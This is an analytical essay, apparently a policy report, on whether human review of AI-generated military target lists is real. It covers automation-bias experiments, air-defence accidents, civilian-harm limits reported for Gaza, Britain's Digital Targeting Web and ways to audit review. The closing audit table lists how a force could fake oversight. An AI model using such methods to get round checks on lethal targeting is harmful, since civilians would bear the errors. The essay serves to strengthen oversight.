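The tick is more dangerous than the alarm because an alarm gives the reviewer something to look at. The absence of an alarm can mean that the program checked the site and found no change, that clouds hid the site, or that there was no recent image to check. Staff who expected Maven to flag stale data seem to have assumed that the data was current when no flag appeared. They would be less likely to make that mistake if the program listed what it had compared, with dates, and reported when it had compared nothing.

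With so many decade-old records, a warning based on age alone might appear on hundreds of entries in the first hours of a war, and officers would soon learn to click past it. A rule could work better. For example, an entry could lapse after a year unless an analyst attaches a recent image and a source other than the database. This would take little staff time in peacetime. Checking 10,000 fixed sites at an hour each would take 10,000 hours a year, the work of about six full-time analysts. They would also be doing the check when nobody is waiting to launch a missile.

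If half of the list had lapsed by 27 February, such a rule would have forced commanders to postpone those strikes, find more analysts or waive the rule. A waiver can be proper, since a missile battery that is about to fire may be worth attacking on old information plus a quick look. But it would be an identifiable decision by a named officer who knew that nobody had looked at the site for years. It would be very difficult to justify for a building that had stood in the same place for a decade.

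## Whether the reviewer judges independently: experiments and accident records

The criterion of independent judgement requires the reviewer's verdict to depend on the evidence and not simply repeat the software's recommendation. A reviewer can have a fresh photograph on the screen and still approve an entry only because the software recommended it. Suppose the software recommends the warehouse, the photograph shows rockets, and the reviewer approves. An independent reviewer would have rejected the entry if the photograph had shown sacks of flour and the recommendation had stayed the same.

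This criterion concerns how the reviewer uses the evidence, whereas the requirement for an independent check concerns where the evidence comes from. An independent reviewer may still agree with good software almost every time, because it is usually right. The reviewer may also treat the software's recommendation as evidence if the software has a known record, and errs only by giving it more weight than that record justifies.

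Most of the evidence comes from experiments with volunteers, and some comes from inquiries into accidents. Researchers can't rerun a wartime decision with a different photograph to see whether the reviewer's decision changes, but they can do something similar in an experiment.

### Telling justified trust from over-reliance

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as Central Command staff reportedly did when they expected Maven to flag stale data. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice even though they have good reason to think it better than their own judgement.

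To separate these faults from sensible behaviour, experimenters use a task with a known answer. The participant answers alone, sees advice that is right or wrong at random, and may then change the answer. There are four possible results:

| | Participant follows the advice | Participant rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Justified reliance | Undue distrust |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Justified rejection |

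These labels are based on results, so they can be unfair. If an adviser is right 90 percent of the time, and a participant is right 60 percent of the time and can't tell good advice from bad, the participant does best by always following the advice, even though one answer in ten will then count as over-reliance. A reviewer of target lists in the same position would be reasoning well but would still be useless as a safeguard, because every wrong entry would pass.

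The useful measure is therefore the difference between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. If reviewers pass 95 percent of both the correct and the wrong entries, the list is no more accurate after their review. If they pass 95 percent of the correct entries but only 30 percent of the wrong ones, their verdicts depend on something besides the recommendation.

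### Friend or foe

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how well 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, could tell whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft with some of its features hidden.

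In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Some of the advice was right, so this figure is not an error rate.

Participants with a moderate background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 25 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to over-rely on it, but a low rate of switching could also mean that people ignored good advice. The results for participants who had done badly in practice support the conclusion better. Their share of good decisions about whether to accept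 a correction from the algorithm rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased.

The participants also did barely better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds. People who know they are guessing have good reason to take advice, so the results probably apply more to uncertain novices than to analysts who know their subject.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

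| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, modelled share of easier rounds where the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row measures over-reliance better because it excludes rounds in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

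The 44 percent in the last row seems to include many people who already had the right answer and kept it, so it probably doesn't show massive distrust. If the advice was right in about half of these rounds, 44 percent of all rounds is nearly nine in ten of the rounds with right advice. Cadets who got 77 percent of their practice rounds right can't have needed correcting that often. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer.

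Cadets also changed their answer almost twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was human made little difference to them. The young civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. A sensible reviewer should respond to an adviser's record, provided that the description is true.

West Point's training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The academy selects its students, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and the cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. The gap remained, however, after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex.

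### Random advice about whether to kill

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. A robot then gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs before choosing whether to fire a missile.

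The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot introduced itself as fallible. Participants did not know that its answers were random.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Right identifications at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
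| Right identifications after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer about 98 percent of the time and became more confident, even though the robot agreed or disagreed at random. This matters for target lists because a reviewer and a program will usually agree, and the reviewer may take each agreement as confirmation that both are right.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people deferred to an expressive humanoid in 67.9 percent of disagreements and to a plain machine with a text display in 65.1 percent. Targeting software looks more like the plain machine, so its lack of human features offers little protection against deference.

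Participants had some excuse. They never learned who had been right, and those online rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Someone who believes that an adviser is better at a task should generally defer to it. But the pattern of disagreement contained a clue. If a person is right in a share *a* of cases, an adviser is right in a share *b*, and their errors are unrelated, they disagree in

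*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)

of cases. A person who is right 72 percent of the time would disagree with a 90 percent accurate adviser in about 32 percent of cases. If the adviser is guessing, *b* is 0.5 and they disagree half the time, whatever *a* is. A participant who was confident of doing better than chance could therefore have inferred that the robot was guessing. Twelve rounds are probably too few to notice this, but a reviewer could keep such a tally over months of work.

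In both experiments, people were less willing to change an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy". That caution is welcome, but a target list constantly works against it. The software recommends every entry on the list as a target, so a reviewer who defers to it always moves towards an attack.

### Advice about acceptable deaths

Reviewers also make value judgements, for example about how many civilian deaths an attack could justify. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied such judgements in 62 US military cadets. For three months, each cadet worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an invented war in which they could sacrifice soldiers to save civilians, sacrifice civilians to save soldiers, or choose a compromise. The options that killed more civilians led to fewer deaths overall.

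After making a first choice, the cadets read their adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About half of the 30 returned to their original choice. Cadets changed 49 percent of first choices with a robot adviser and 48 percent with a human one.

The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so a change of mind doesn't count as over-reliance. All the cadets received advice, so the experiment also can't show how many would have changed their answer if they had simply been asked again without it. Still, the results raise a difficulty for the view that proportionality is the commander's personal judgement. If a program's first recommendation emphasises military benefit, many commanders may adopt its weighting and regard it as their own.

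The similar results for robots and humans also suggest that some apparent automation bias is ordinary deference to an adviser, which would remain if a human analyst replaced the program. But different analysts will make different mistakes, while a program can apply the same mistaken weighting to every entry in every headquarters.

### Whether the remedies work

Making reviewers record their own verdict before they see the software's does not ensure that they judge independently. Holbrook's participants did this and still gave way to the software in most disagreements. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so recording a verdict may have helped somewhat. It might work better if reviewers who switch have to name the evidence that changed their minds and a colleague reads the explanation.

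Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate for a set time before the advice appears, or showing advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-reliance, but the task was planning healthy meals, so it is weak evidence about military targets. A delay also helps only if the reviewer has something to examine. Holbrook's participants could look at the unmarked image for as long as they liked, but the symbol was no longer there, so looking longer could not help.

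Explanations have a mixed record. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, as Kahn and colleagues summarise it, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A message that the program chose a man because of "communication patterns" may reassure a reviewer without giving them anything to check. Showing the three calls that raised his score and the date the phone last changed hands would be more useful.

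The verb a system uses to report a target may affect how much people trust it. In a target-labelling experiment, *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people distrusted a software agent most when it said what it "thinks" a target is, and less when it said it had "marked" the target. The two versions also gave the person different roles, so the verb may not be the cause. If it is, a confident label such as "marked" could discourage questions, but making people doubt all advice equally would not help them find the bad entries.

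The evidence for training is the most encouraging, but what the training teaches matters. The cadets did better than civilians, while in the nine-country survey people with a little knowledge of AI followed its advice more than those with none. A one-hour introduction that mainly demonstrates what the software can do might therefore make reviewers worse. A course that gave reviewers wrong entries, let them decide on each one and then showed them what they had missed would at least give them practice at catching errors.

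Making the software more accurate can make reviewers less likely to catch its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera reported that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. The list may still become safer, because better software makes fewer mistakes for reviewers to miss, but the reviewers then contribute less to its safety.

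### Patriot and Aegis

Air defence has the longest record of people supervising automated weapons. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to shoot them down. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) shows that the two systems have very similar functions. In each, people can identify a radar contact themselves or let the system do so, and can fire manually or let the system fire unless someone stops it. The Army and the Navy used these options very differently.

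Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Training relied more on drills than on judgement. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that the two shootdowns were among only 11 Patriot engagements in the operation.

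In some of these incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack. That approval looks like automation bias, but even an attentive operator might have shot down the Tornado. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft had not answered the electronic query that distinguishes friend from foe. A Pentagon review blamed a series of human and technical failures, including the system's displays, software and operating philosophy.

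After the shootdowns, Patriot crews had to get authorisation from the air force before firing. That gave somebody outside the battery a chance to object, but it was too slow for ballistic missiles and, in one researcher's words, "took Patriot out of the fight". Crews also received slightly longer training, though Bode and Watts report that the training was not substantially different. If a target list needed similar outside authorisation, the delay would matter much less, because a target such as a warehouse will usually still be there in an hour.

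The Navy preferred to have people make the decisions. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft with Aegis, and a 1991 training manual warns them that the identification equipment may be faulty. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was equipped with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats and had received warnings of an attack, reported a descending military one.

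The Vincennes crew did not seem to recognise the system's information at all, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. Researchers often cite the case as one of undue distrust, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the crew rejected the system's output. If the crew never recognised the information, they saw what they expected to see and did not weigh the system's answer. Their verdict was then independent of the evidence as well as the machine, so it fails the criterion as badly as a reflexive approval would.

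The record shows that the same functions can leave operators with very different roles, depending on the default setting, the number of people involved and what their training rewards. The comparison can't establish which service had the better policy, because Patriot and Aegis crews faced different threats in different wars and there are only a few accidents to compare. The Navy's manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it may reflect lessons that the ship's crew never had.

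### Whether air defence has made a thin human role seem normal

Bode and Watts studied 28 air defence systems and looked more closely at four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They found that as designers automated more functions, operators went from controlling the system to supervising it. The remaining job is small but impossibly complex, since the operator must understand in seconds what the machine has done and decide whether to stop it. Accidents have led to changes in tactics but not to a fundamental rethink. Bode and Watts argue that decades of this practice have created an unspoken norm that a minimal human role is acceptable, and that this undermines the effort in Geneva to agree on a stronger norm.

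One proposal sets three conditions for real control in a specific attack. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the system's decision instead of over-trusting it. They should also be able to abort the attack.

An Iranian crew lacked at least the second of these on 8 January 2020, when it shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 with a Tor-M1 system, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had just attacked bases housing US troops and expected retaliation. Its air defence network had warned crews that cruise missiles were on the way. The Tor-M1's short-range radar gave the crew about ten seconds to interpret the data, and the crew apparently had no full picture of civilian air traffic. The operator sought authorisation but could not get through.

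Iranian officials blamed human error. Bode and Watts reply that this explanation distracts from how the technology and the organisation shaped the decision. They are right that the operator was in a very bad position. But it isn't clear whether the system was in automatic or manual mode, and the false warning of cruise missiles came from the network. The disaster is better evidence that people make mistakes when they have ten seconds to decide and the wrong expectations than that they trust a program too much.

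The claim about norms is harder to test. A catalogue of systems shows what states have bought and can do, but it doesn't show what officers consider acceptable, and the four detailed cases are all failures. Air defence crews also have a reason to decide quickly that doesn't apply to most target lists, because they may be killed by an incoming missile if they wait too long. Someone who cites Patriot as a precedent for approving buildings as targets in seconds would be ignoring this difference. If Bode and Watts are right, the practice will spread anyway, because officers used to confirming a machine's output in one setting will see nothing odd about doing so in another.

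### From the laboratory to the target list

None of these experiments used serving targeting staff working on real folders. The differences don't all point the same way:

| In most of the experiments | In reviewing a target list | Likely effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants answer before seeing the advice | The entry is already a recommendation when the reviewer opens it | Larger |
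| The advice is wrong about half the time | Wrong entries are less common if the software is any good | Larger |
| The task lasts minutes | The work lasts for shifts and months | Larger |
| Nobody senior wants a particular answer | Commanders may want more targets | Larger |
| Participants are novices | Reviewers have training and experience | Smaller |
| Participants can't look for more evidence | Reviewers may request an image or call a colleague | Smaller, if they have time |
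| Participants decide alone | Several people see the same entry | Smaller if they judge separately, larger if each relies on the others |
| The deaths are imaginary | The deaths are real | Unclear |

The rarity of errors probably matters most. In an experiment where half the advice is wrong, people who doubt it are often right. If 2 percent of the entries on a list are wrong, a reviewer has to examine 50 on average to find one mistake. Most careful checks will seem wasted, and a reviewer who skips one will usually miss no error. Reviewers who rarely hear about mistaken strikes will not learn that the checks are needed.

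Long service may make this worse. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, argues that nobody can concentrate on a job that is mostly doing nothing, and that operators who only approve a machine's actions eventually lose the skill to supervise it. The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 provides some support. The autopilot shut off and the crew stalled the aircraft, and investigators and commentators later worried that automation had left pilots with too little practice at flying in difficult conditions. Targeting staff who still build some folders by hand would keep more of their skill than staff who only approve finished ones.

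*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* argues that a lack of time to deliberate could increase over-trust, and that a pilot who receives a rapid list of targets from a drone might overlook a civilian aircraft on it. This is a prediction about future combat, but it fits the experience of air defence crews.

Experience should have the opposite effect, if reviewers find out whether their earlier verdicts were right. Real stakes may make a reviewer more careful when the target is a house full of people, but the crew of the Vincennes knew that lives were at stake, and the stress seems to have made their judgement worse.

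A force should therefore not take the cadets' 8.3 percent as an estimate of how many wrong entries its officers would pass. In the easier rounds, the aircraft had enough visible features to show the right answer. When a target folder is built on an old record, even a completely independent reader may find nothing wrong. Holbrook's figures don't transfer directly either, because those participants had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's answer. The experiments are better at showing what changes reliance, such as confidence in one's own answer and beliefs about the adviser, than at predicting an error rate in war.

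Kahn and colleagues describe their West Point study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population and call for tests with sergeants, other services and mid-career officers. An armed force could run a more realistic test during an exercise. Experienced reviewers would spend several weeks working through ordinary folders, a few of which contained deliberate errors. Half would see the software's recommendation from the start, and half would see it only after recording a verdict and the evidence for it. If both groups passed the same share of the wrong entries, the recommendation had not misled them, and the force should look for the cause in the folders or the pressure to approve.

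## Control exercised in advance through thresholds and rules

If people who review entries tend to follow the software, a force may do better to focus on decisions it can make calmly in advance. On this view, a target list is under human control if people with the right knowledge and authority have set the rules that produce it and the force follows those rules, even if nobody judges each entry. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls this "prior control", in which people make the moral decision before the problem arises, and contrasts it with control in real time.

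Armed forces already take several decisions of this kind, and each leaves something open:

| Decision taken in advance | Who usually takes it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of target the force may attack | Political leaders and the senior commander | Whether this building is of that kind |
| The threshold | Commanders, advised by engineers | Whether this entry is one of the errors |
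| The permitted civilian harm | Senior commanders, advised by lawyers | How many people are in the house tonight |
| The area and period | The commander of the operation | Who has since moved in |
| Who may approve a strike | Senior commanders | Whether that person looks at the evidence |

### A pilot who never sees the target

Merel Ekelhof, then a researcher at VU University Amsterdam, spoke to more than fifty military practitioners about how they choose targets. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), she gives the example of an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a military compound on a night of heavy rain. The pilot has a description of the compound, its coordinates and an estimate of the civilian harm. Clouds hide the ground, so the pilot flies to where the satellite-guided bomb can reach the compound. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses a switch.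 The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or assesses whether the attack is lawful.

Before this pilot took off, others had checked the compound, taken legal advice and estimated the harm. Few people would therefore call the strike uncontrolled, though a campaigner might say that the pilot only presses a button when a computer indicates. Ekelhof concludes that many people share control over a strike, at different times, and that it is a mistake to look for control only in the person who releases the weapon.

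Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, describes how representatives of NATO member states approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military stores, before the military procedure begins. Ekelhof also argues that software which determines what data analysts see can influence the choice of targets at least as much as an autonomous weapon does. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* makes a similar case with a scenario in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants. Considering only the operator's role would overlook the designers and the planner who authorised the weapon for that area.

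This account describes military practice much better than the picture of one officer deciding alone. But when many people share a decision, it may be that none of them actually makes it. Ekelhof concedes that each step limits the control of those who come later, and that careless use of the new technology could leave nobody accountable. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* treats the sharing of agency between people and machines as a basic ethical and legal difficulty that engineering alone probably can't remove.

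The F-16 strike is reassuring because somebody had looked at that particular compound. Suppose instead that a program had proposed the compound as a target, and that the engineers expected analysts to check the output, the analysts assumed the commander had chosen a safe threshold, the lawyer relied on the analysts' description, and the pilot trusted them all. Nobody would then have judged whether the compound was military, even though everyone had made a decision.

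A force can look for such gaps by listing each fact that makes a strike lawful and, beside it, the person or rule that established it. If nothing is listed beside "still in military use", adding people to the procedure won't close the gap unless one of them is assigned to establish that fact.

### Rules that compensate for a weakness

Wood defends advance control in more detail. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. In his view, people need to be in the policy loop, and a weapon can be under meaningful human control after launch even if nobody can call it back.

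Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar shape, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can distinguish a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can prevent some errors by keeping the weapon away from farms and building sites, or by using it at night, when enemy tanks still operate but farmers have stopped work. The commander can prevent others by adding a camera, requiring several sensors to agree, or loading a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must never attack.

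Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argued that autonomous weapons could be lawful in many situations, provided that people decide when and how to use them in the circumstances at the time. An essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law likewise treats human control broadly, as the structures people create to manage war, and adds that a weapon that can't comply with the resulting rules is impermissible.

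Wood's argument assumes that armed forces act in good faith, that users know the weapon's limits, and that the weapon doesn't keep learning in the field. He also considers an objection that is important for target lists. An officer who sets the parameters of a recommendation program, and then tells analysts to act on its output, seems to be doing the same as the commander with the anti-tank weapon. Wood replies that the commander plans beforehand, while the analysts defer to a machine's answer.

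That reply is about the analysts, but the objection was about the officer, who might have thought just as hard as the commander but can know less about where the system is likely to fail. The anti-tank weapon has trouble with bulldozers, and a commander can find out where they are. A program that scores people by their phones may have trouble with phones that have recently changed hands, and no officer can draw a line on a map around those.

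### Civilian deaths approved in advance

A limit on civilian deaths is a rule of the same type. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, the Israeli military permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one suspected junior militant. They also said that it several times authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians in a strike on a battalion or brigade commander. The New York Times found that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike.

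The IDF told the Guardian that its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for every target, and that it does not make these assessments "categorically". The two accounts are compatible if the numbers only determined who could approve a strike, as they do in American doctrine. Somebody must still judge whether the expected harm would be excessive, even when it is below the limit. If officers treat every strike below the limit as permitted, they only have to check that 15 expected civilian deaths is under a limit of 20, and never have to explain why killing this militant justifies those deaths.

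Whoever set these limits exercised control, and probably far more than the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name. But the limits work only if the estimate of civilians is right. Abraham's sources said that a program took the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to have left. If half were thought to have left, the program counted five people in a house where ten had lived. To save time, the military did not watch the houses to see who was there.

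Families usually flee together, so suppose that five of ten such houses are empty and the other five still hold ten people each. The program counts five people in every house, which gives the correct total of 50 but the wrong figure for each house. Under a limit of seven, officers could bomb any of the ten. The real situation may have been worse, because the tracking program alerted officers when a man came home, and a man is more likely to come home to a house where his family still lives.

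A limit per strike also does not limit the total number of civilians killed. A thousand strikes, each within a limit of 20, could kill 20,000 civilians. According to the New York Times, an order of 8 October capped the number of civilians that strikes could endanger at 500 a day, but the military lifted the cap two days later. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, told the newspaper that officers might have read such a cap as a quota to fill.

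*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. Fixed limits give a reason to take that position seriously. A commander who considers a strike can refuse it even if the rules allow it, but a rule that approves every strike under a limit of 20 removes that option.

### "Human by exception"

Britain is designing a system around advance control. Its Digital Targeting Web will use connected systems to link weapons and speed up battlefield targeting decisions, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. The government has pledged more than £1 billion and promised a basic version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. Ministry of Defence slides describe the plan as "autonomous by default, human by exception", the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in November 2026.

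Ministers, unlike the slides, describe human involvement as the default and its removal as the exception. Official policy since 2022 has promised context-appropriate human involvement, and the government told a House of Lords committee that its approach to military AI already has caution built in, according to Computer Weekly. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said he always insists on a human in the loop, but that it must be possible to remove that person when necessary. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that some officials want human involvement to be optional. The slides aren't policy, but engineers build to a default, and an operator who must interrupt a running process has a different job from one who must start it.

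Which errors reviewers can catch depends largely on who chooses the exceptions, the entries sent to people for review. Suppose a list has 1,000 entries, 50 of them wrong, and the software refers the 100 with the lowest confidence scores. Those 100 include 30 of the wrong entries, and the reviewers catch 27. That leaves 23 wrong entries on the list, 20 of which no person has looked at. An entry like the school at Minab would probably be one of the 20, because an old but consistent record would not lower the software's confidence score. If commanders instead chose the exceptions by type, such as every building in a town, a reviewer would see the school whatever its score.

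The UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which sets tasks for developers, tells them to "assume automation; prove trust". It asks for operations at machine speed, "policy-as-code" (rules written so that software can enforce them), and records that nobody can alter afterwards. Some of this would strengthen advance control. Code could block every entry without a recent photograph, and a permanent record could show who lowered a threshold and when. But the document asks developers to prove trust through security and transparency, which do not ensure that a system proposes the right targets.

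RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web* criticises the project for its organisational complexity, funding problems and "dearth of outcome metrics". RUSI's later paper, *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, finds strong foundations but also gaps, and recommends exercises at realistic scale that measure battlefield outcomes. RUSI's main concern is whether the ministry can deliver. The lack of outcome metrics is at least as serious for civilians, because when nobody judges each entry on a target list, measured results are the main evidence that the rules work. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* recommends delegating authority to speed up operations, while keeping robust legal and ethical safeguards.

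Automation is easier to justify by speed than by volume, because some targets disappear in minutes and more staff would not help with those. Supporters of the British plan can point to Ukraine, whose government said that its DELTA system supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. But reviewing 2,000 targets for half an hour each would take 1,000 hours, which 84 people could cover in twelve-hour shifts.

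### Approving a list from a sample

A force can also check some entries and approve the whole list on the result, as the Israeli military reportedly did with Lavender. Suppose that staff check 300 entries, chosen at random, and find 90 percent of them right. If *p* is the share that is right and *n* the number checked, the usual 95 percent interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which gives 0.90 ± 0.034, or roughly 87 to 93 percent. If staff repeated the exercise many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true share. On a list of 37,000 people, the interval corresponds to between 2,600 and 4,800 wrong entries. Checking 3,000 entries would narrow it to about 89 to 91 percent.

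The interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the checkers are right, and they may not be. If 20 percent of the entries are wrong, and checkers who rely on the same phone records mistakenly confirm half of those, the sample will show about 90 percent accuracy when the true figure is 80. A larger sample would make the force more confident in the 90 percent figure without correcting it.

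The result also applies only to entries like those in the sample. The invented district of 100,000 adults shows how quickly it can go out of date:

- **The threshold changes.** At 90, about 91 percent of the list is right. Lowering the threshold to 80 adds 450 people, of whom only 200 are members, so 44 percent of the new entries are right. A fresh sample of the whole list would show 70 percent and hide how bad the additions are.
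- **The population changes.** The force takes the same software, still set at 90, to a district of the same size with 100 members instead of 1,000. If it works equally well there, it lists 50 members and about 50 others, so half the list is wrong. The same could happen in the original district as the force kills or captures members and fewer remain to be found.
- **The definition changes.** If 270 of the 300 people in the sample have some tie to the armed group, but 60 of those are clerks or police officers, the list is 90 percent right about ties and 70 percent right about fighters.

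The Israeli military reportedly sampled Lavender's output two weeks into the war, so the sample could not have covered people whom officers added later by lowering the system's threshold.

Even a current and accurate average is a poor guide to whether one person is correctly listed. A list of 1,000 names might be 90 percent correct overall, but 98 percent correct for the 800 people whose phones have stayed with their owners and only 58 percent correct for the 200 whose phones have recently changed hands. A man in the smaller group is far more likely to be listed by mistake than the average suggests, and checking his file would show which group he is in. The average is a reasonable starting point when nothing else is known about someone, but the law requires the force to find out more if it feasibly can. The average also comes from a sample, and unless the man was in that sample, its result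 would have been the same whether or not he was a fighter.

Armies reasonably accept batches of ammunition after testing samples, because the shells in a batch come from one production run and the army that accepts a few duds suffers most of the harm. People on a target list have much less in common, and those harmed by errors never agreed to the error rate. Too many errors in a sample are still a good reason to stop using a list. If the sample is good, it can justify further use of the software to find leads, but somebody then has to check them.

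### Which targets suit advance control

Advance control works best in automatic air defences. POST reports that these have been in service for decades and that, by one estimate, 89 countries have them. Britain's Phalanx gun, for example, defends ships against incoming missiles. Sari (2026) observes that forces have so far used autonomous systems mostly against objects that are military by nature, in places with few civilians, but expects both the targets and the places to become more varied.

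| Target | What the software must detect | Likely error | Is advance control enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a ship | A fast object on a collision course | A friendly or civilian aircraft | Usually, with narrow settings |
| Air defence radar | Its signal | A civilian radar | Usually |
| Warship on the open sea | Its shape, sound and signals | A merchant ship, or a crew that has surrendered | Usually, away from shipping lanes |
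| Warehouse used for rockets | Its present use | The rockets have gone | Only with a recent check |
| Person with a high score | Membership of an armed group | A relative, a clerk or a phone's new user | No |

Rules set in advance suit radars and warships because the feature used to identify them is part of what makes them dangerous. A radar that stops transmitting is harder to find, but it also stops guiding missiles. A fighter who gives away his phone is still a fighter, and his score passes to whoever uses the phone next. When the enemy adapts to the software, the force therefore misses some radars, but a list of people comes to include civilians by mistake. Commanders can also identify conditions that make a rule about ships unsafe, such as a nearby shipping lane, and exclude them.

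This comes close to the Red Cross's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The line isn't perfectly sharp. Wood's anti-tank weapon falls on the permissive side only where there are no bulldozers, and a uniformed soldier is easy to recognise until he is wounded or raises his hands. A boundary on a map also can't always replace judgement about the person inside it. POST mentions fixed guns, used by Israel for border defence, that can automatically aim and fire at people who approach. A person's presence in a forbidden strip of land doesn't show whether they are an attacker, a farmer or a lost child.

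The case against relying on a program's threshold would be weaker if the program identified fighters almost without error in tests that used independent evidence and continued as people changed their habits. No published test of Lavender comes close to meeting this standard.

Advance rules can still be very useful for lists of people if they are used to forbid strikes. A commander can rule out attacks on family homes, set a minimum for the score threshold, or make entries lapse after a month. If such a rule is wrong about someone, the force misses a fighter it may find again, whereas an error in a rule that approves everyone above a score means someone is wrongly killed on the basis of phone data.

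## How to measure whether review is real

The remaining criterion is measured performance, by which review is real if reviewers reject wrong entries much more often than right ones and if a rejection stops the strike. This criterion is needed because reviewers may change nothing even when an armed force sets time limits, hires more reviewers and writes careful rules.

### What an auditor could observe

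An auditor from outside the chain of command who can read the system's logs and interview reviewers in private could usefully check six things, though a force can fake each of them.

| What the auditor observes | What it can show | How a force can satisfy it in form only |
|---|---|---|
| Time per entry | Whether there was time for the required checks | Reviewers leave the folder open until the minimum has passed |
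| Sources opened | Whether reviewers looked beyond the software's summary | Reviewers click through files unread, or the files all repeat one record |
| Rejection rate | Whether anybody ever refuses | Reviewers reject a few entries at random, or staff add weak entries for them to reject |
| Reasons recorded | What evidence the verdict rested on | Reviewers paste in a standard paragraph |
| Power to refuse without penalty | Whether a refusal counts | The rules grant the power, and superiors punish anyone who uses it |
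| Errors caught | Whether review improves the list | The test uses only errors that are easy to spot |

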